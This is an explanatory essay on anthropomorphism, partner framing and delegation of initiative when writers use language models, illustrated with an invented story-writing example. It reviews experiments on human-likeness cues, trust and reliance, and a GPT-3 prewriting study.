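# How people come to treat language models as creative partners and when they let them lead

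## The basic ideas of anthropomorphism, initiative and delegation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to write fiction, brainstorm and design things. Many users think of the chatbot as a tool. Others call it a collaborator or a "second mind", and some let it supply the ideas that they then write up. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have a separate term for almost every part of this behaviour. The terms are easiest to learn from an example, so an invented one follows.

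Ines is writing a short story for a competition. Her premise is that a ticket inspector on an overnight ferry recognises a passenger whose funeral he attended. She asks a chatbot how a ferry crew counts the people on board, and uses the answer in her opening. She then asks for ten possible titles and keeps one. Later she gets stuck because she doesn't know why the dead man is on the ferry. She tells the chatbot she has run out of ideas and asks what the story should be about. It suggests that the man faked his death to escape a debt, that the inspector had guaranteed the loan, and that the two have until the ferry docks to settle it. Ines types "ok, go on" and gets a plan of the scenes. That evening she tells a friend that she and the chatbot worked out the plot together, and that it really understood what she was going for.

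### What "partner" can mean

When Ines tells her friend that the chatbot understood her, she is anthropomorphising it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions, understanding or feelings, to something that is not human. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo treated it as a common tendency that varies in strength with circumstances, and tried to explain when it appears.

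Some features of a product invite users to attribute human qualities to it. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, call these features anthropomorphic cues. They include phrases like "I think" and "I feel", a name, a voice or an avatar. The way a program works alongside the user can also be a cue. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, built a text editor in which the AI's cursor moves around the draft and types its suggestions letter by letter, as a person would.

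Mind perception is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental capacities. (Usage varies. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* makes it the wider term, because people also perceive minds in one another, and sometimes deny them.) Researchers usually measure it along two dimensions, which go back to Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They asked people to compare thirteen characters, among them a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot, on eighteen mental capacities, and the ratings fell into two groups:

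- **Attributed experience** covers capacities to feel, such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, pride and joy.
- **Attributed agency** covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. In short, it is the capacity to plan, reason and pursue goals that someone ascribes to another being or thing.

Respondents credited God with a great deal of agency but little experience, so people can attribute one without the other. Ines attributes agency to the model if she thinks it planned the twist, and experience if she thinks it enjoyed the story. Agency probably matters more for creative partnership, because a chatbot's replies look like the work of something that remembers, plans and thinks, whatever process produces them. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* disputes the two-part scheme and argues for a single dimension. *The theory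 of mind and human–robot trust repair* points out that people also differ in how much agency and experience they see in the same robot. The same chatbot can therefore seem like a mind to one writer and a text generator to another.

Ines could still mean several things by calling the model a partner. It may be a figure of speech, as when people say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that cars have wants. It may be a social habit, if she types "please" and would feel slightly rude turning down a fourth plot in a row without having any view about what the model is. Nass and Moon explained politeness towards computers as overlearned behaviour, and held that anthropomorphism could not account for it. Or it may be a belief about minds, if Ines really thinks that the model understood her story and chose the twist to suit it. Some users also play along knowingly, much as readers do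 with a novel.

Anthropomorphism can be a belief that the model has judgement, a form of politeness or a figure of speech, and each would lead to reliance in a different way, if at all. A writer who believes that the model has judgement has a reason to defer to it. A writer who is only being polite might still let a weak suggestion stand, and the figure of speech may change nothing. All three writers could agree with a questionnaire item such as "the AI understood me", which makes it hard to study the effects of belief. Partner framing, which means seeing or presenting the model as a collaborator or teammate and not as a tool, is easier to study because a company or an experimenter can change how a chatbot introduces itself.

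### Delegating work and giving away the lead

Delegation is giving the model part of a task. Initiative is deciding what happens next in a joint task, for instance by proposing an idea for the other party to develop. Ines delegates something every time she sends the model a message, but she keeps the initiative for the first half of the session.

| What Ines types | What she delegates | Who has the initiative |
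|---|---|---|
| A question about how crews count passengers | Finding a fact | Ines |
| A request for ten titles | Producing candidates | Ines |
| "What should the story be about?" | Finding the core idea | The model |
| "Ok, go on" | Planning the scenes | The model |

Ines decided that the story needed a title, asked the model for ten and chose one herself. But she let the model decide the plot, on which everything else in the story depends.

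In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown looked for signs of such handovers in the wording of conversations. They separated task initiative, held by whoever is directing how the job should get done, from dialogue initiative, held by whoever is leading the conversation at that moment. In their example, a student wants to take a course and asks who teaches it. If the adviser just gives the name, the student keeps the lead. If she objects that the student lacks a prerequisite, she takes the dialogue initiative. If she also recommends a different course, she takes the task initiative as well.

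Some phrases are fairly reliable signals of who leads. A factual question usually leaves the lead with the asker, while a question about whether a plan is any good tends to pass on only the dialogue initiative. "Any suggestions?" offers both kinds of initiative, and so does a bare "yeah" or "ok", because the speaker adds nothing new. So Ines gives the lead away twice, and the second time is easier to miss. The scheme doesn't fit creative work perfectly. Chu-Carroll and Brown count a request to summarise the plan as giving up both kinds of initiative, although the person who makes it has just decided what happens next. By the same logic, the ten titles might count as a handover. They developed the scheme turn by turn from conversations about moving freight by train, but what matters in a story is who sets its direction over many turns.

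Delegation has competing definitions too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes it as transferring the authority to carry out a task, and adds that users also give up much of their say over how the system does it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, which suits a company that hires out work better than it suits a novelist. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) divide delegation into execution (how much of the work the AI does), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how far the AI directs the activity) and authority (whether a person must approve the important steps). They write that these "need not move together". After "ok, go on", the model has most of the execution and the leadership, but Ines still has the authority because she can delete all of it.

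*Agentivism* (2026), a theory of learning with AI, gives a reason to doubt that this leftover authority counts for much. It holds that people can delegate and still learn as long as they frame the problem, set the criteria and decide what counts as acceptable reasoning or evidence. Delegation does harm when those jobs pass to the system unnoticed and the learner mostly picks from or accepts fluent text. Ines isn't trying to learn anything, but she also went from framing the problem to approving answers.

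### Mixed-initiative interaction

Computer scientists were thinking about how people and computers could share the lead long before chatbots could write stories. Carbonell (1970) applied the term "mixed-initiative" to computer teaching in *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Conventional teaching programs of the time worked through questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. Carbonell proposed giving the program a network of facts and concepts so that it could generate its own questions and also answer the student's.

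The idea became prominent in interface research in the 1990s, when designers disagreed about where to put their effort. Some favoured direct manipulation, in which the user works the controls herself and can predict their effects. Others favoured interface agents, programs that track the user's activity and act on her behalf. Mixed-initiative interaction was a proposal to combine the two. Introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Marti Hearst described it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best when it helps most.

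It is hard to know when a program should step in. Horvitz treated this as a decision under uncertainty in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, and built a program called LookOut to test the approach. LookOut scans the email a user has opened and estimates the probability p that she wants to schedule a meeting. Let B be how much better off she is if the program steps in when she wanted help, and C how much worse off she is if it steps in when she didn't. The expected gain from stepping in, compared with waiting, is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C / (B + C). If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as welcome help does good, the program should act only when p is above three quarters. LookOut can also ask the user what she wants before acting, which is often sensible when p is neither high nor low.

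An ordinary chat window doesn't need this calculation. Yin and colleagues note that prompting in turns has been the dominant way of using language models since their public release. The model generates text only after the user sends something, so the user's wording mostly determines when the lead shifts, though a reply about passenger counts can still end with an unrequested plot.

This shows that initiative can mean either starting the work or directing it. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, uses the first sense, and sorts ways of working by the AI's autonomy (how independently it operates) and its initiative (whether it waits for the user or starts by itself). For Weiss, delegation combines high autonomy with low initiative, and co-creation is high on both. An editor that comments on a draft unasked has high initiative and low autonomy. By this measure, the chatbot showed no initiative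 when it supplied the ferry plot, because it had waited for Ines to ask. In creative work, who supplies the direction usually matters more than who starts, and a model can supply it even if it only writes when prompted.

### Prewriting, and divergent and convergent thinking

Ines gave up the lead during prewriting, the stage when a writer finds and arranges ideas before a first draft. The term comes from the writing scholar D. Gordon Rohman, who divided the writing process into prewriting, writing and rewriting. *It Felt Like Having a Second Mind* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses Rohman's account, in which prewriting means actively working on ideas and plans, not just having a good idea.

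Prewriting depends heavily on divergent thinking, which means generating many different answers to one problem. Convergent thinking narrows these to one that works, such as a finished draft. Most creative work needs both, often in alternation. Ines left the divergent thinking about titles to the model and did the convergent thinking herself. The plot also called for many answers, but she accepted the only one she received.

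That carries a risk of fixation, in which a person's later ideas stay close to the first ones they see. Once the dead man has a debt, it may be harder to think of other reasons for him to be on the ferry. Handing over at this stage also affects the story more than handing over later, since a model that polishes the last paragraph doesn't change its premise.

Work is human-led when the person supplies and develops the core idea, and model-led when the model does. Experimenters sometimes define these terms slightly differently. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, called a mode human-led if the model used questions or suggestions to get people to elaborate their ideas, and model-led if it rewrote the ideas independently. In their model-led mode, the model develops a person's idea, whereas Ines's request for a plot also let the model supply the idea.

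### User agency, sense of control and ownership

Attributed agency is the agency Ines ascribes to the model, while user agency is her actual power to decide what gets made and how. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often call both "agency".

Sense of control is the user's feeling of directing the work, and it can be mistaken. Suppose the chatbot had produced three plots and Ines had picked one. She might feel in control because she had made a real decision, but she would have had no part in drawing up the options. A writer can also make the opposite mistake. She may feel swept along by page after page of generated text while still making every important decision herself.

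Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, regardless of legal ownership or the byline. Ines's name goes on the competition entry either way, but she might feel that the story is hers because the premise and the sentences are, or that it stopped being hers when the debt became part of it. Control doesn't guarantee ownership, since someone can direct a ghostwriter closely and still feel that the text belongs to someone else. Weiss regards diluted ownership as a drawback that comes with co-creation, and advises users to invite the AI's contribution and then reassert their own judgement and voice.

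### The chain from human-like features to over-reliance

The common worry about AI as a creative partner joins many of these ideas into a chain with five links:

1. The chatbot has human-like features.
2. The user attributes a mind to it.
3. She trusts it, in the sense that she expects its output to serve her purposes even where she can't easily check.
4. She hands over the initiative.
5. She becomes over-reliant, which means that she depends on the model beyond what serves her own aims. (This is hard to pin down in creative work, where there is no correct story to compare hers with.)

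Ferrario and colleagues review ethics literature that describes a similar process, in which users take a chatbot for an expert or an authority, form false beliefs about what it understands and rely too heavily on its advice. Most of the 22 works they review argue for their conclusions without collecting data.

The chain can break at any point. Ines may notice the chatbot's friendly "I" and attribute nothing to it. She may attribute a mind to the chatbot but think it has poor taste, or she may trust it as she trusts a spellchecker, without thinking it has a mind. She may trust it with titles but never with plots. She may well have handed over the plot mainly because it was late and she was stuck, rather than because she trusted the chatbot. And if she entered the competition only to please a friend, letting the model lead may have suited her aims well.

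The influence could also run the other way, with people relying on a model for ideas first and calling it a partner afterwards. A survey that finds partner talk and heavy use together fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one factor, for example by giving half of the participants a chatbot with a name and a personality, and see whether the next one in the chain changes. Such an experiment still tests only the link between those two factors.

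## What makes a chatbot seem like a partner, and what that changes

In several experiments, researchers have changed how a program looks or behaves, or what people hear about it beforehand, and then asked people what they think of it. Fairly small changes can make a program seem more like a partner. It is much less clear whether people then rely on it more, and the best evidence on that comes from studies using factual questions.

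### Why people respond socially to computers

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. Often they did. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it higher when that computer asked for the ratings than when a second computer did, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when speaking to that colleague.

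The "computers are social actors" theory, as Yin and colleagues describe it, holds that people apply the norms of human interaction to technology even when its human-like cues are primitive. A modern chatbot has far more of these cues, since it answers questions, apologises and refers back to earlier messages. The theory doesn't require people to believe that the technology has a mind.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo asked instead why people anthropomorphise things. They argued that it depends on what people know, how much they need to explain or predict something, and whether they lack company. Ines knows a lot about people and very little about language models, so when the chatbot does something unexpected, she first thinks of human motives. If they are right, a writer who works alone at night and can't tell why the chatbot keeps killing off her narrator should see the chatbot as more human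 than a writer who gets what she asked for and then meets friends does.

Both theories are older than ChatGPT, and people may have changed since. Yin and colleagues cite two such criticisms. Gambino and colleagues point out that people now interact with technology differently, and Lang and colleagues argue that common use can desensitise them to it. An effect researchers found when talking computers were a novelty might shrink once people talk to one every day.

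### Help that arrives while you are typing

Yin and colleagues tested whether the way an AI joins in affects how people see it, separately from what it writes. They built three versions of their text editor, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o and offering both replacement wording and comments in the margin.

In the first version, the AI gave feedback only when the writer pressed a button. In the second, its suggestions appeared instantly while the writer was still typing. The third version added the moving cursor, which wandered through the draft as if reading it, fidgeted a little, and then went to a passage where the AI typed out a suggestion. The researchers based this behaviour partly on watching and timing eight colleagues as they commented on an essay in progress.

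Forty-eight people took part, sixteen for each version. They had about 25 minutes to write an opinion piece on how smartphones affect daily life and then filled in two questionnaires about the AI. Afterwards they tried the other two versions on a paragraph each and compared them in interviews.

Participants generally found the unprompted suggestions more human and more collaborative. Some liked getting the editing done as they wrote, and some got new ideas when they were stuck. But the AI had access only to the words on the page, not to what the writer planned to say next. One participant was confused by suggestions to add things they were about to write anyway, and others lost their train of thought.

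The suggestions also steered people. Participants said that comments on an early paragraph could change the argument in a later one, and several disliked this when they already had strong ideas. One wanted the AI to help with brainstorming and then stop making suggestions. This steering is the closest the experiment comes to the AI taking the lead, because the AI could propose a direction before the writer had settled on one. However, the evidence comes from interviews, and some participants were only guessing how the AI would affect their writing.

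The cursor let writers see which passage the AI was working on, so they could carry on somewhere else. It also made the AI seem more attentive. One participant felt that the AI with the cursor was reading the whole text, but acknowledged that the previous version must have been doing so too.

The AI was also rather unpleasant to use, and people said they felt watched. One left a sentence unfinished to see what it would do, and another felt that something was chasing their cursor and that they ought to type faster. A third found it hard to get ideas down casually because the comments came too early. That would be a serious problem in prewriting, when most ideas are still rough.

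It's unclear whether this social pressure makes people more likely to accept suggestions. One participant was more receptive when an animation made the AI appear to have put effort into its edits. Another found the AI easy to ignore because they didn't have to consider anyone's feelings.

The results of the two questionnaires were odder. In the first, people rated how competent, dependable, human-like and flexible the AI was as a communication partner. The second was a general measure of how people perceive an artificial agent, including their trust and engagement. Higher scores are more favourable.

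| Version of the editor | Partner questionnaire, total | Human-likeness in communication | General questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on request | 76.3 | 19.5 | −4.4 |
| Unprompted suggestions | 64.7 | 15.5 | −12.1 |
| Unprompted suggestions and a cursor | 77.4 | 20.0 | 1.9 |

In the interviews, people described unprompted suggestions as more human than feedback on request, yet the questionnaire scores for human-like communication went down. Yin and colleagues suspect that people expect more human-like communication from an AI that joins in like a person, and that the second version didn't meet this expectation while the cursor partly did. They advise designers to make a system either fully human-like or fully machine-like.

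Sixteen people per version is a small sample for these conclusions. Only two of the fifteen statistical comparisons fell clearly below the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and both were between the first version and the second. The improvement from adding the cursor was borderline significant. The first and third versions had almost identical partner scores (p = 0.91), so the most human-like editor seemed no better a partner than the one that waited for somebody to press a button.

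### Voices, avatars and typing speed

Other experiments have found stronger effects from simpler cues. *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement* (Rezwana and Maher, 2022) compared a silent program with one that talked. The 38 participants sketched a chair for gamers and a shopping cart for elderly people, using a different version of the program for each. Both versions supplied sketches as inspiration. The silent one had only buttons, while the other had a cartoon pencil that introduced itself, asked whether people liked each sketch, and apologised if they didn't.

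Neither version had any AI behind it. The program took sketches from a prepared collection, and when a participant asked for something that looked like their own drawing, a hidden researcher chose it. The talking version was therefore no more capable than the silent one, but people still thought it was smarter. On a ten-point scale, they rated it 6.42 for being more like a partner than a tool, compared with 5.03 for the silent version. In interviews, 30 of the 38 participants said it felt more like a collaborator, mostly because it had talked to them.

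This effect may be smaller than it appears. Everyone used both versions and then answered a direct question about partners and tools, so they could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. Twenty-seven people were happy with the design they made with the talking version, but it had ended the session by congratulating them on doing a great job. Eleven people preferred the silent version, nine of them because it was faster, even though they agreed that the talking version was more like a partner.

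In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people rated an AI writing tool as more human-like when its text appeared at a slow or medium speed than when it appeared quickly. They rated fast text as more human-like than text that appeared backwards or in random order. The type of writing made no substantial difference to these ratings.

Making AI advisers seem more human may not change how people use their advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from a panel of three AIs on judgements about income, reoffending and dating. Some saw plain advisers, and others saw advisers with photographs, names and a conversational style. The two groups were about equally accurate on all three tasks. They may still have relied on the advice to different degrees, since following more of it can leave accuracy unchanged if the extra advice is right about as often as the person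 would have been. The human-like group also had only around 30 people per task, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

### Presenting a model as a companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested partner framing directly by changing only what people heard about language models beforehand, whereas the studies discussed so far changed the program itself. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third as potential companions with intentions of their own. The videos were otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them.

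Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people weren't just repeating what they had heard.

A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological groups. These don't quite match attributed agency and attributed experience, since "having intentions", for instance, ended up in the emotional group. The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, from 4.47 to 5.00. It raised ratings for emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15 and left physiological capacities at the bottom of the scale. Even after the companion video, most people didn't think that a language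 model feels much, though they found the idea slightly less unlikely.

In this experiment, the companion video led people to see more of a mind in language models but didn't make them more trusting. The companion group reported the lowest trust in what language models produce, at 4.31, and the tool group the highest, at 4.77. People who had watched the tool or machine video were also more confident of getting a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched no video.

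Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment nine months later to see whether the videos affected behaviour. They asked 604 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses contradicted themselves, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which a person gave the same answer as Theta.

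People agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. These differences were not statistically significant. The machine video did make people a little warier of responses that contradicted themselves. Their agreement fell from 87% to 57% when they saw one, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all the groups.

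A correlation also seems to support the chain. Each extra point of cognitive capacity that people attributed to language models went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, while attributions of emotional capacity didn't reliably predict agreement. But the companion video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, a shift of that size would raise agreement from about 75% to about 76.5%, which this experiment couldn't have detected. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of companion framing on reliance in trivia questions, but not a small one.

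The correlation may also have little to do with minds. The cognitive items in this second study were reasoning, computation, knowledge, memory and intelligence, and someone could rate a search engine highly on several of these. Free will, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, which are closer to what people usually mean by a mind, were all in the emotional group. The simplest reading is that people rely more on a system they think is capable.

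Average ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in the first experiment to 5.22 in the second, which fits the idea that people become less impressed as they get used to the technology. Part of the fall may come from a change in recruitment, because the researchers screened out frequent users the second time instead of people who knew a lot about AI. But the companion video had as much effect as before, so familiarity may not make people less open to being told that a language model is a companion.

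### Warmth, competence and trust

Trust and human-likeness also diverged when people talked to real chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used prompts to vary how a Google model behaved. They varied its warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence) at three levels each for 58 participants, and two kinds of empathy for another 57. Each person had 18 short interactions with the chatbot about one topic (biology, American history, healthy living or relationship advice) and rated it along the way on seven-point scales.

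Going from the least warm chatbot to the warmest raised perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points, while competence had no significant effect on it. Competence mattered more for trust, raising it by 2.31 points from the lowest level to the highest, compared with 0.60 for warmth. Most of the gains came between the lowest and middle levels, so making a moderately friendly chatbot very friendly added little.

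The two kinds of empathy had weaker effects but show the same split. Affective empathy, in which the chatbot appears to share the user's feelings, made it seem more human but didn't make people trust it more. Cognitive empathy, in which it appears to understand the user's state of mind, increased both trust and how human it seemed. This may matter for creative work, where people can naturally say of a useful suggestion that "it understood what I was going for." A reply that accurately restates a writer's premise and builds on it shows both apparent understanding and competence.

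People also rated the chatbot as more human-like when they discussed relationships or their lifestyle than when they discussed history or biology (4.09 against 3.32 in the warmth and competence group), but their trust in it didn't differ significantly. Writing a story is often closer to a conversation about relationships or lifestyle, although nobody in this study wrote one.

Kadambi and colleagues also warn that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human. Their statistics don't clearly support this, because the effect of warmth on human-likeness didn't vary significantly with competence. The main result is better supported, and it weakens the simple version of the chain. Friendliness makes people trust a chatbot slightly more, but making it better at the task increases their trust much more. The participants were mostly students in their early twenties, and they reported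 their trust without having to act on it.

### Calling the AI a collaborator

The label a company chooses for its AI can put people off. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025), practising musicians resisted when researchers presented an AI to them as a collaborator. Many said their work was about conveying a feeling, which they connected with having a human body, and they treated "collaborator" as an almost sacred word that people shouldn't use for a machine. They much preferred "tool", and were willing to use an AI-based tool in their own practice. The findings can't be generalised to all musicians, but they show how calling an AI a partner could reduce its use, since people who care about creative collaboration may think the product can't live up to the label.

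### Does seeing a partner lead people to give up the lead?

A chatbot that seems like a partner may have more influence over what people write. Writers don't ask a spellchecker what their story should be about, but they might ask someone whose judgement they respect, so calling a chatbot a collaborator may make the question seem natural. Rejecting a collaborator's fifth idea may also feel more awkward than closing a list of search results. And if the AI offers ideas unprompted, as in the editor that Yin and colleagues built, the writer may have to respond to them before finishing her own.

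But people also hand over decisions to things they don't see as partners. Drivers, for example, let a satnav choose the route. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the tool video produced the most trust, so people may be most comfortable delegating to something framed as a tool. Partner framing could even make people work harder. One participant in Rezwana and Maher's sketching study paid more attention with the talking program and thought the design had improved as a result.

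Neither argument has had a proper test. Attributing mental capacities to a model and trusting it are attitudes, and a person can hold both without letting the model choose the plot. No published experiment appears to vary how human-like a chatbot is, leave people free to use or ignore its ideas in a creative task, and count how many they adopt.

Some studies have part of this design. Rezwana and Maher varied human-likeness in a creative task, but they told everyone to include at least three of the program's inspirations, so the number people included is weak evidence of what they would have chosen. Chen and colleagues measured what people did with a model's answers, but the questions were factual.

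Factual questions may be a poor guide to creative work. *Nonslop* (2026), a writing game that researchers built to observe small decisions about using AI, included both factual and creative prompts. Players took up very few AI suggestions when the prompt called on their imagination or on what they could see around them, possibly because an AI's suggestions seem more helpful when people think there is a correct answer. Some players may also have turned suggestions down to avoid penalties under the game's rules. Still, if people adopt few suggestions in creative tasks to begin with, a friendlier chatbot has more room to change their behaviour than it does when they already agree with three answers in four.

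A better experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could write a set of story ideas in advance and give every participant the same ones. Half would get them from a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner, and half from a plain panel. Fixing the ideas is important because a prompt that makes a model warmer can also change what it suggests, and researchers then couldn't tell whether people were responding to the warmth or to the suggestions.

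The researchers would also need to record where each story's premise came from, not just how much generated text it contains. Even if Ines wrote every sentence of the ferry story herself, the idea for the debt would still have come from the chatbot.

### When the reliance comes first

Ines called the chatbot a collaborator after it had given her the plot. She may have seen it as a partner because it had led. "We worked out the plot together" describes fairly accurately how the work got done, though "it really understood me" is not accurate.

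*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the role people see in a system follows from how they work with it. It reports that a system tends to seem like a tool or an assistant when users keep a lot of control, like a partner when they share it, and like a leader or manager when they have little. Waiting for instructions also makes a system seem more like a tool. The role can change during a single project, since users may welcome a collaborator while they are looking for ideas and then prefer an assistant for the details.

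The way an interface presents its output can have a similar effect. The review describes a system whose designers meant its summaries as notes on the user's draft. Some users thought they were supposed to include the summaries in their text, which gave the system a bigger role than its designers had planned. Users also differ. In one study the review covers, younger children tended to treat a system as a partner, while older children treated it as a tool.

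Chen and colleagues came close to testing whether using a language model makes it seem more like a mind. They randomly varied whether people answered the factual questions before or after rating the mental capacities of language models. If use had this effect, people who had already worked with Theta should have given higher ratings, but there was no significant difference overall. Ratings of cognitive capacities were lower after using Theta in both the companion group (5.41 against 5.83) and the tool group (4.79 against 5.33).

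This is weak evidence against the reverse direction, because Theta was wrong half the time and often contradicted itself. Using such an unreliable model should lower anyone's opinion of it, and the experience is very different from that of a writer who has just saved her story with a chatbot's help. The random order also makes the correlation between attributed cognitive capacity and reliance harder to interpret, because about half of the participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to agree with Theta.

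A third factor could lead a writer both to see a chatbot as more human and to use it more, even if neither causes the other. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would expect a lonely writer to see more of a person in a chatbot, and she might also use it more because she has nobody else to discuss her drafts with. Personal subject matter made the chatbot seem more human in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, and a writer may also be more likely to get stuck on a personal story and turn to the chatbot for help.

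To test the reverse direction, researchers would have to randomly assign who supplies the premise. One group would develop their own idea with the model's help, and the other would develop an idea the model proposed. Everyone would use the same chatbot under the same name, and the researchers would ask whether it had seemed like a tool or a partner only after the stories were finished.

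## What writers mean by a "second mind" and who leads at each stage

Without running an experiment, researchers can still watch people develop stories with a model and note when they let it supply the ideas, as Wan and colleagues did with 15 students in Hong Kong. One student said that working with the model felt like having a second mind, which gave the paper its title. In context, he was mostly praising how easy the model was to overrule, though the phrase sounds like a description of a partner.

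### How the prewriting study worked

The participants were 20 to 28 years old and studied creative subjects such as media, design and literature. Wan and colleagues looked for people with little or no technical expertise in AI, so that such knowledge wouldn't shape how they used it. Each participant went through three sessions:

1. The researchers gave the participant a genre, such as horror or science fiction, and a sheet of paper to treat as an imaginary writing program with an AI inside it. The participant sketched how they would use techniques like mind maps, lists and free-writing with the AI's help.
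2. The participant worked out a storyline with GPT-3 and then a slogan to promote it, such as a film title or a social media advert, while explaining aloud what they were doing.
3. In an interview, the participant looked back on what had worked and what hadn't.

The paper session came first because people in a pilot study had fixated on whatever the real program happened to offer.

Participants used GPT-3, which is older than the models behind ChatGPT. They typed into OpenAI's Playground rather than an ordinary chatbot. On this web page, the model continued their text or filled a gap they had marked. The model had no name, face or personality, so it lacked most of the cues that make a chatbot seem human. If people still came to see it as a partner, this was more likely because of how they worked with it than how it presented itself.

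### Three stages and who led them

Wan and colleagues sorted their observations into three stages, based partly on existing theories such as the psychologist Graham Wallas's 1920s account of creative thinking. Wallas thought that ideas form below awareness, and he called the moment they enter awareness "illumination."

| Stage | What the writer starts with | What the writer wants | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
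| Ideation | No ideas | New ideas | The model |
| Illumination | Vague thoughts | Clearer thoughts | The writer |
| Implementation | A concrete idea | To try it out in writing | The writer |

Participants wanted to lead most of the time. They let the model take over only when they had no ideas or got stuck, which often happened during implementation and sent them back to ideation.

During ideation, writers usually asked for keywords or short outlines, and they tolerated a lot of weak output as long as something in it was new. Even mistakes could help. GPT-3 gave one participant the title "the demonic dough" for a horror story that had nothing to do with baking, and she started thinking about a supernatural baking lesson. When GPT-3 repeated an entry that another participant had already written in her timeline, it reminded her that she could trap her alien in a time loop. The table lists the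 model as leading during ideation, but the time loop was the writer's own idea.

The opposite happened during illumination. One participant, P4, had a vague idea for a phone app involving fireflies, summer nights and the user's heart rate. She put all of this into one rather messy prompt, and GPT-3 described an app in which the user's heart rate changes how often the fireflies flash. P4 was amazed, and said the model seemed to understand what was in her mind. It makes sense to call this human-led because the initial ideas were hers, but GPT-3 supplied the connection between the heart rate and the fireflies, which her prompt hadn't specified and which made the idea into an app.

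The table is a good guide to who was asking for what, but less so to where the ideas came from. Wan and colleagues built it by looking for common patterns in recordings, drawings and interviews, and they didn't trace each idea in the finished storylines back to the person or the model.

### One story through the stages

P4 also wrote a science fiction story, which went through all three stages, though not in order. In the story, a black hole swallows an astronaut called Alan, who discovers the truth about the universe just before he dies.

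While free-writing the opening scene with GPT-3, P4 stopped at a sentence in which the black hole pulls in the spaceship and Alan dies. She found the sentence confusing and wanted suggestions for how he died, which took her from implementation back to ideation. She thought it would be odd to put an instruction in the middle of a scene, so she left a gap after "killed by". GPT-3 filled it with something like "the intense force", completing the sentence when she had wanted help with the plot.

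GPT-3 also turned P4's storyline into a film script. She thought the details were vivid but called the ending corny. In the last scene, people in a military lab cheer because Alan's sacrifice has saved the universe. Her film was about discovering the truth, but GPT-3 had written a superhero film. The other endings she asked for seemed vague and inconsistent with the rest of the story, and she wanted the model to explain how they fitted.

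P4's work on her title belongs to the illumination stage. She already had the word "lights" in mind, as a contrast with the black hole, and asked the model for a title of up to six words that used her keywords.

P4 said she judged what the model gave her by asking whether it matched what she expected, whether she could accept any difference, and how she might fit a new idea in with her own. This kept her in charge even when the model was producing most of the text, but it depended on her having expectations. People are most likely to let the model lead when they have the least to judge it by. P4 could tell that the superhero ending was wrong because she knew what her film was about. When the chatbot suggested the debt to Ines, she had no explanation of her own to compare it with.

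### The "second mind" remark in context

P3, a 28-year-old who said he knew nothing about AI, compared the model to a second mind that worked in parallel, processed all the context and offered ideas when asked. He liked collaborating with it "while I still had control", because he could delete what he didn't like, ask for another version or write the passage himself.

Another participant, P2, went further and preferred the model to people. He said human collaborators have thoughts of their own and may not understand what he is trying to write, but the model could do exactly what he asked. A co-writer that has no aims of its own and stops when told to is closer to an ideal assistant than to a partner.

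P3's remark is weak evidence of anthropomorphism. He credited the model with a limited kind of agency, processing context and having ideas, but did not suggest that it had feelings. "It felt like" makes the phrase a comparison, and "a second mind" could as easily mean extra capacity for his own thinking as another person's company. Wan and colleagues also ran the whole study in Mandarin and translated it for the paper, so the exact English wording is only limited evidence of what he meant.

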